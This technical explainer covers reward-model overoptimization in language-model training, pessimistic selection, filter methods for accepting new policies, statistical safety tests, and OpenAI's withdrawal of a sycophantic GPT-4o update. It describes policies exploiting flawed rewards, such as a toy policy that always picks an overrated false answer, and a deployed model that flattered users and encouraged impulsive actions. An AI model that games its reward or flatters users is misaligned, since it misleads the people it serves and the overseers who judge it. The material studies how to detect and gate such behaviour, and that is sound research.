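p(y) = q(y) × max(0, (S(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. The algorithm draws n responses from the reference policy and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, (S(y) − λ)/β, until it accepts one.

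With β = 0.1, C makes up 0.13% of responses in the three-response example, and the average true reward is 0.997. A larger n only makes the sampling more accurate, so it doesn't make C more common. The algorithm needs about 13 draws on average to accept a response. The same procedure with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would need about 8,800 draws, because that policy makes C 8,800 times as likely as before.

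The ideal β is ε/√C, and a developer usually knows neither quantity. Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions. With the weakest reward model and n = 8,192, best-of-n lowered the Phi-3-Mini model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, because it used the best β for each task while n stayed fixed.

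They suggest that tasks whose answers are only right or wrong make best-of-n look good. The best policy for these tasks spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then already close to optimal.

### Reward models that train against the policy

A reward model can also learn from the responses a policy produces when optimizing against it. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 framework, adversarial preference optimization, that alternates between training the policy to raise its score and training the reward model on trusted preference data. They object that during each round of policy training, the policy still optimizes the current scores without allowing for error in them, so it can overoptimize before the reward model is next corrected. The classifier discussed earlier, which learns to tell human demonstrations from the policy's responses,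 is another example of this approach.

These methods correct the reward model only to the extent that the trusted responses are better than the policy's. If the policy's responses become better than the trusted ones, the same training lowers the scores of those improvements. This is an inference, but it matches the toy problem, where the conservative line slopes the wrong way after too much correction.

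### An error that every labeller shares

Most of these methods treat scarce data or disagreement between models as a sign that the learned reward may be wrong. Suppose instead that response C in the three-response example is a flattering but false answer, and that annotators give it a 2 although its true reward is still −1. The reference policy gives A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%, so its average true reward is 0.2. Comparisons are plentiful, and every reward model learns the annotators' scores exactly. The results below are inferences from each method's formulas.

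| Method | What its guarantee assumes | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The average of the models, or at least one of them, is right | No disagreement, so the policy always gives C |
| Last-layer uncertainty | The true reward is nearly linear in the features, and the labels reflect it | Uncertainty shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and only the KL penalty restrains C |
| Supported tokens | The learned reward is right on supported text | C is supported, so the policy always gives C |
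| Worst-case reward | The true reward produced the comparisons, and the data cover a good policy | The policy approaches "always C" as data accumulate |
| Pessimistic selection | The developer knows the real error and the coverage | No β beats the reference policy |

The supervised loss offers some protection while its weight is large, because it pulls the policy towards the preferred responses. But C makes up 16% of those responses, a larger share than under the reference policy.

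With pessimistic selection, the average true reward is exactly 0.2 for every β of 0.5 or more, because the gains from A and the losses from C cancel. It falls to −0.25 at β = 0.2 and to −1 at β = 0.1. The guarantee still holds because it uses the real error, but ε is now 0.95. Up to a constant factor, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.7 against always giving A, out of a possible 2. A developer who measured the error on held-out labels would find ε = 0. The formula for the ideal β would then also give zero, and the selection rule would choose C whenever it appeared among the samples.

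## Filter rules for accepting or rejecting a new policy

Conservative methods all produce a single score for training. Once developers have trained a new policy, they usually have several measurements of it, such as how often people prefer its answers and how often those answers are harmful. These measurements can conflict, as when the new policy is more popular than its predecessor but slightly more harmful. Developers must then decide whether to accept it, as engineers must when a new wing has less drag but exceeds a stress limit.

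The traditional solution is a penalty function, which subtracts a weight times the constraint violation from the objective. The violation is the amount by which a design exceeds its limits, or zero if it meets them all. *A Brief History of Filter Methods* (Fletcher, Leyffer and Toint, 2006) explains why the weight is hard to choose. It must exceed a value that depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. If it is much too large, the algorithm must follow the boundary of the permitted region closely, taking only short steps.

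Suppose the toy problem has an extra rule that the policy's mean, x, may not exceed 0.5. True reward has a slope of 1 there, so a small violation gains about one point of reward per unit of x. With a weight of 0.5 on violations, the best compromise is x = 0.75, which breaks the rule. Any weight of 1 or more gives x = 0.5, but the developer would need the slope of the true reward at the solution to know this.

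### Pairs instead of a weighted sum

Roger Fletcher proposed the filter as an alternative to penalty functions in a 1996 talk. *Nonlinear programming without a penalty function* (Fletcher and Leyffer, 2002) describes how it lets an algorithm accept a step that improves either the objective or the constraint violation. The algorithm keeps a list of pairs, each with the objective value and constraint violation of an earlier design. It rejects a candidate if any pair in the list dominates it, meaning that the pair is at least as good on both measures.

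The table applies this rule to four invented checkpoints of a policy, tested in alphabetical order. It also shows two weighted sums.

| Checkpoint | True reward | Violation | Reward minus violation | Reward minus 10 × violation | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | Keep |
| B | 1.3 | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.7 | Keep |
| C | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −1.3 | Reject |
| D | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.4 | Keep |

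The filter rejects only C, which is worse than B on both measures. If every checkpoint instead has to beat A on a weighted sum, the rule rejects D and accepts C with a weight of 1, and rejects both B and C with a weight of 10. Weights between 2 and 3 give the same decisions as the filter. If each checkpoint has to beat the last accepted one instead of A, only weights between 2.67 and 3 do. A developer could find this range only after measuring all four checkpoints.

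A candidate that beats A on any weighted sum must be better than A on at least one measure, so A can't dominate it. Fletcher and colleagues therefore describe the filter as less restrictive than a penalty, at least when the list has a single entry. With more entries, the filter can be stricter, as checkpoint C shows.

The filter doesn't determine which of A, B and D to release. This choice doesn't arise in optimization algorithms, which continue until the violation reaches zero, but a developer who stops earlier must decide how much violation to tolerate. The algorithms also start with an upper limit on the violation, set by adding to the list a pair that excludes every candidate above the limit. A limit of 0.15 would exclude B, whatever its reward.

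### Why the filter needs a margin

With dominance alone, an algorithm could accept an endless series of tiny improvements and approach a design that still breaks the rules. Fletcher, Gould and colleagues (2003), in *Global convergence of a trust-region SQP-filter algorithm for general nonlinear programming*, therefore add a margin. Written for rewards, a candidate with reward R and violation v passes if, for every pair (Rⱼ, vⱼ) in the filter,

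v ≤ (1 − γ)vⱼ or R ≥ Rⱼ + γvⱼ

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, a candidate compared with A needs a violation of at most 0.09 or a reward of at least 1.01. A candidate at (1.005, 0.099) is slightly better than A on both measures, but the filter rejects it. The decisions about B, C and D stay the same.

The margin forces the violation towards zero if the algorithm keeps adding pairs. Each pair can be plotted with violation on one axis and reward on the other, next to a square with sides of γvⱼ that covers slightly lower violations and slightly higher rewards. A later pair must lower the violation or raise the reward by at least γvⱼ, so its own square can't overlap the earlier one. If every violation stayed above some level ε, every square would have an area of at least γ²ε², and only finitely many would fit because rewards and violations are bounded. With rewards spanning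 two points, violations of up to 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, at most about 21,000 squares fit. That is far more policies than anyone would test, so the violation isn't guaranteed to get close to zero within a practical number of tests.

### What else the convergence proofs require

With the filter alone, the algorithm could reach a permitted design with a poor objective. If each candidate cuts the violation by 10%, the filter accepts all of them, even if the reward falls every time. Fletcher and colleagues' algorithm adds a second test to prevent this. When the surrogate predicts a better objective, the actual improvement must be at least a fixed fraction of the predicted one, much as in the ratio test. When the surrogate predicts a worse objective, usually because the step mainly reduces the violation, only the filter test applies.

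The algorithm adds a pair to the filter only in the second case or when it has to repair a violation, so designs with zero violation never enter the filter. If one did, it would block every lower-reward candidate with any violation at all, and the algorithm might be unable to continue from a design that breaks the rules.

Sometimes no step within the trust region can satisfy even the approximate constraints. The algorithm then enters a restoration phase, ignoring the objective and reducing the constraint violation until it finds a design that the filter accepts. Restoration can fail by getting stuck at a design where every small change makes the violation worse. Fletcher, Gould and their co-authors accept this limitation because finding a permitted design, or proving that none exists, can be as hard as the original problem.

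The proofs assume that the objective and the constraints are twice continuously differentiable, that the designs stay in a bounded region, and that the surrogates' curvature is bounded. The algorithm then has three possible outcomes:

- The restoration phase fails.
- The algorithm stops at a stationary point, which for a constrained problem means that no small permitted step improves the objective to first order.
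- It keeps returning close to a permitted design that is either stationary or has constraints too degenerate for the usual conditions to apply.

These theorems use exact gradients at the current design. *Multi-Objective Trust-Region Filter Method for Nonlinear Constraints using Inexact Gradients* (Berkemeier and Peitz, 2022) instead uses fully linear surrogates, whose errors shrink at the required rates as the trust region shrinks. Every objective and constraint needs such a surrogate, and each surrogate must match the true value at the current design. Some of the designs then approach a "quasi-stationary" point. This result is weaker than the usual one, but becomes the same if the constraints are well behaved at that point.

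The method also has to evaluate the true functions at designs that break the constraints. For a language model, people would have to judge responses from policies that exceed the limit on harmful answers, so these tests would have to happen before release.

A filter can also reject a step that moves much closer to the solution. Penalty methods have the same problem, and Fletcher and colleagues had hoped that filters would avoid it, but they found a counterexample. The task is to minimize 2(x₁² + x₂² − 1) − x₁ on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, where the best point is (1, 0). From the point on the circle at an angle of 0.1 radians, the standard step reduces the distance to the best point from 0.1 to 0.005. But the objective rises from −0.995 to −0.985 and the constraint violation rises from 0 to 0.01, so the filter rejects the step. An extra correction for the curvature of the constraint usually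 solves this problem.

Filters have worked well in practice, and the optimization package IPOPT uses one. Gould and Toint's *Nonlinear programming without a penalty function or a filter* instead uses a "trust funnel", a limit on constraint violation that tightens as the algorithm proceeds. A developer could do the same by lowering the permitted rate of harmful answers after each accepted policy, without keeping a record of earlier pairs.

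### The filter and the ratio test on the same problem

*Formulations for Surrogate-Based Optimization with Data Fit, Multifidelity, and Reduced-Order Models* (Eldred and Dunlavy, 2006) compares the two acceptance rules. One of its test cases is the Barnes problem, which has two design variables and three nonlinear constraints. For the ratio test, Eldred and Dunlavy had to combine the objective and the constraints into a single number using a merit function, such as a penalty function.

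The table shows how many true evaluations each rule needed to reach a local optimum with local surrogates, which are linear approximations at the current design. The runs optimized surrogates of the original objective and constraints, without relaxing the constraints. Only the first of the three starting points satisfies the constraints.

| Merit function | From (30, 40): filter / ratio test | From (65, 1): filter / ratio test | From (10, 20): filter / ratio test |
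|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | 58 / 66 | 73 / 46 | 66 / failed |
| Lagrangian | 40 / 33 | 38 / failed | 58 / failed |
| Adaptive penalty | 43 / 41 | 40 / 36 | 48 / 48 |
| Penalty that grows on a schedule | 42 / 32 | 37 / 31 | 51 / failed |

The filter converged in all 12 settings and the ratio test in eight. The ratio test needed fewer evaluations in six of those eight, including one where it needed 32 and the filter needed 42. This trade-off is plausible because the ratio test requires progress in a single number, which is efficient when that number balances the objective and constraints well but can block useful steps when it doesn't.

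The pattern didn't hold for every surrogate. With surrogates that also used data from the previous design, the filter failed in three settings that started from (10, 20) where the ratio test converged. On a set of larger problems, the filter again seemed more reliable, but neither rule was clearly more efficient. Eldred and Dunlavy call the number of failures surprising and say it is too early to recommend one combination for general use. They used the ratio test for their engineering application, a tiny mechanical switch.

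The filter runs in the table also depended on penalty weights. Eldred and Dunlavy used the filter to accept or reject steps but still needed a merit function to set the radius, which is why the filter's results differ between rows. The manual for Dakota, Sandia's optimization software, describes the same arrangement. Its *acceptance_logic* setting uses the filter by default to accept steps, while the radius depends on the ratio.

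### Choosing the two measures for a policy

There seems to be no published case of a developer using such a filter to accept or reject policies, so applying it to language models is an inference. The phrase "safety filter" has a different meaning in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026). There, the filter computes the control that a system applies at each moment, and the optimization adjusts the filter's parameters.

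For a language model, the objective could be the share of prompts on which people prefer the new policy's answer to a fixed baseline's. The violation could be how far the rate of harmful or false answers exceeds a limit. If there are several limits, Fletcher, Gould and their co-authors take the largest excess. For example, a policy that gives false answers 3% of the time against a limit of 2%, and flattering answers 5% of the time against a limit of 1%, has a violation of 0.04. The developer still has to choose how to weight the limits against each other, by deciding whether a one-point excess of false answers is as bad as a one-point excess of flattery.

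A filter that a developer can compute without human ratings might use the learned reward as the objective and the KL divergence from the reference policy as the violation. The toy problem shows the weakness of this filter. The table lists four policies in the order they are tested, and the last column shows the results when the true reward replaces the learned reward.

| Mean of the policy, x | KL divergence (nats) | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward | Filter with learned reward | Filter with true reward |
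|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | +1 | +0.75 | Keep | Keep |
| 1 | 0.5 | +2 | +1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 2 | +4 | 0 | Keep | Reject |
| 3 | 4.5 | +6 | −3 | Keep | Reject |

The learned reward and the KL divergence rise together, so no policy dominates a later one and the filter never stops training. However, the policy at x = 1 has a higher true reward and a lower KL divergence than both later policies.

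The violation also needs to be checked against its true value. In the three-response example, the reward model scores the good answer A at 1 and the bad answer C at 2. Suppose a classifier trained to detect harm gives C a score of 0.01 and A a score of 0.02. A policy that always gives C then enters the filter at (2, 0.01), and the filter rejects a later policy that always gives A, because its pair is (1, 0.02). A filter that uses learned scores can therefore do more damage than accepting one bad policy, because the overrated pair stays in the list and blocks better policies. A developer could reduce this risk by using learned scores only to select candidates and recording only pairs that people have measured in the filter.

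### Noise in the measured pairs

Measured rewards and violation rates contain sampling error, which the filter's proofs don't account for. Suppose the violation in the checkpoint example is a rate of harmful answers, a single reward judgement has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer collects 500 judgements of each kind for every checkpoint. C is truly worse than B on both measures, but it has about a 6% chance of appearing better on reward and a 3% chance on violation. C needs to appear better on only one measure to pass the comparison with B, so it has about an 8% chance of passing if the errors are independent.

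The filter is most lenient when a new policy is no better than the old one. A policy identical to its predecessor has a 50% chance of looking better on each measure, so it has a 75% chance of passing under plain dominance, compared with 50% under a weighted sum.

As the list grows, the bias reverses. If n equally good policies go through noisy tests, the chance that the last one passes is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, which is 75% for the second policy, 29% for the tenth and 5% for the hundredth. The policies with the luckiest measurements stay in the list, so later ones need similarly lucky measurements to pass. Periodically remeasuring the policies in the list would correct this but require more judgements.

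The margin doesn't solve the problem because it shrinks with the violation. If 1% of answers are harmful and γ = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 percentage points. A developer would need about 200,000 judged answers from each policy to distinguish a rate of 1.0% from 0.9% with a 5% chance of error in either direction. A fixed margin larger than the usual sampling error would be more practical, but the developer would lose the guarantee that the violation approaches zero and could expect it to fall only to about the size of the margin.

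### Testing many policies on the same prompts

Developers often reuse one evaluation set for every checkpoint, which saves effort but makes the best result look better than it is. Suppose 100 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each one's win rate is estimated independently from 500 judgements. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the best of the 100 will on average show a win rate of 55.6%. Fresh judgements of that checkpoint would average 50%, its true win rate.

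Formal tests have the same problem. If a developer tests 20 policies that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so that each policy has a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. Each test then needs about 1.8 times as many judgements to have the same chance of detecting a real improvement.

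This correction assumes that the developer chose all 20 candidates in advance, but in practice earlier results influence later candidates. If the developer learns only whether each policy passed or failed, counting the possible candidates still gives a guarantee. The second candidate can depend on one result, the third on two, and so on, so there are at most 2²⁰ − 1 possible candidates, or about a million. Dividing the 5% among all of them requires about 4.5 times as many judgements per test as a single test. If the developer sees exact scores or reads individual judgements, the number of possible candidates has no such limit and the guarantee no longer holds. Training a policy on the test judgements has the same effect, so labels used for both testing and training should go into training only after the test that uses them.

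### Requiring evidence that a policy is safe

A filter accepts a new policy by default, whereas a statistical safety test keeps the old policy unless there is strong evidence that the new one meets a limit. To run the test, the developer splits the data in two, uses one part to train or select a new policy, and tests that policy once on the other part.

The number of answers that must be judged depends on the limit set for the harmful-answer rate. A policy whose harmful-answer rate is exactly 0.1% gives n harmless answers in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. So if judges find no harmful answer among 2,995 independent ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For a limit of 1%, 299 harmless answers are enough.

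Such a strict test rejects many safe policies. A policy with a true harmful-answer rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 2,995 answers with none harmful. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A larger test that allows a few failures would reject fewer safe policies. With either test, the result applies only to prompts like those in the test, and only to harms that the judges recognize.

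The two rules could be used together, with a safety test to check whether a policy meets the fixed limits and a filter to track trade-offs between policies during development. This combination is also an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on language models.

### Adjusting the weights during training

An algorithm can also adjust penalty weights as it runs instead of avoiding them. Alexandrov's *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* uses a merit function whose penalty weight rises only when necessary. Suppose a step is predicted to make the cost worse by 0.3 and reduce the violation term by 0.1. With a weight of 1, the predicted result is a loss of 0.2, and the algorithm would reject a useful step. Alexandrov's rule raises the weight above 6, which makes the predicted improvement at least 0.3. The weight affects only how the algorithm evaluates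 steps, not how it computes them.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes the policy-training method closest to a filter. In each round, the algorithm samples behaviour from the current policy, estimates how the reward and the constraints would change, and computes an update. If no update within the allowed step size seems to satisfy the constraints, it computes a recovery update, which resembles a restoration phase. It then shortens the update until the estimated constraints hold. Unlike a filter, it keeps no record of earlier policies. It also checks the new policy using data from the current one, so it adopts the new policy without first measuring it.

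*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) applies constraints to several reward models at once. Each model scores a different aspect of quality, and beyond some point a higher score comes with worse answers. The paper found that this point depends on how strongly the reward models correlate with one another, so a developer can't find it for each model separately. The method limits each score to its useful range by weighting the reward models with Lagrange multipliers, which change during training according to whether the policy exceeds the limits.

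In the toy problem, limiting the gain in learned reward to 2 would stop the policy at x = 1, the true optimum, and the developer wouldn't have to choose a KL coefficient. But the developer would again need truth checks to know that the limit should be 2. Moskovitz and colleagues also describe a way to search for the limits within a single training run, using evaluations of the policy's real quality.

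Adjustable weights determine the direction of the next update, and a filter then accepts or rejects the resulting policy. The filter can therefore reject a bad policy even if the weights that produced it were wrong, as long as someone measures what went wrong.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

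OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the subject, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

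Before the release, offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

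A filter would probably have accepted the update too. With users' approval as the objective and sycophancy as the violation, the new model had higher approval but was more sycophantic, so the old model didn't dominate it. Only an upper limit on sycophancy could have excluded it. OpenAI had no such limit because none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. Users' approval was also a poor check on the model's true quality here, since flattery can raise approval directly.

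After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In filter terms, this adds the missing upper limit. It also gives testers a veto over problems that no evaluation measures yet, although OpenAI gave no rule for how serious a tester's doubt must be to stop a release.
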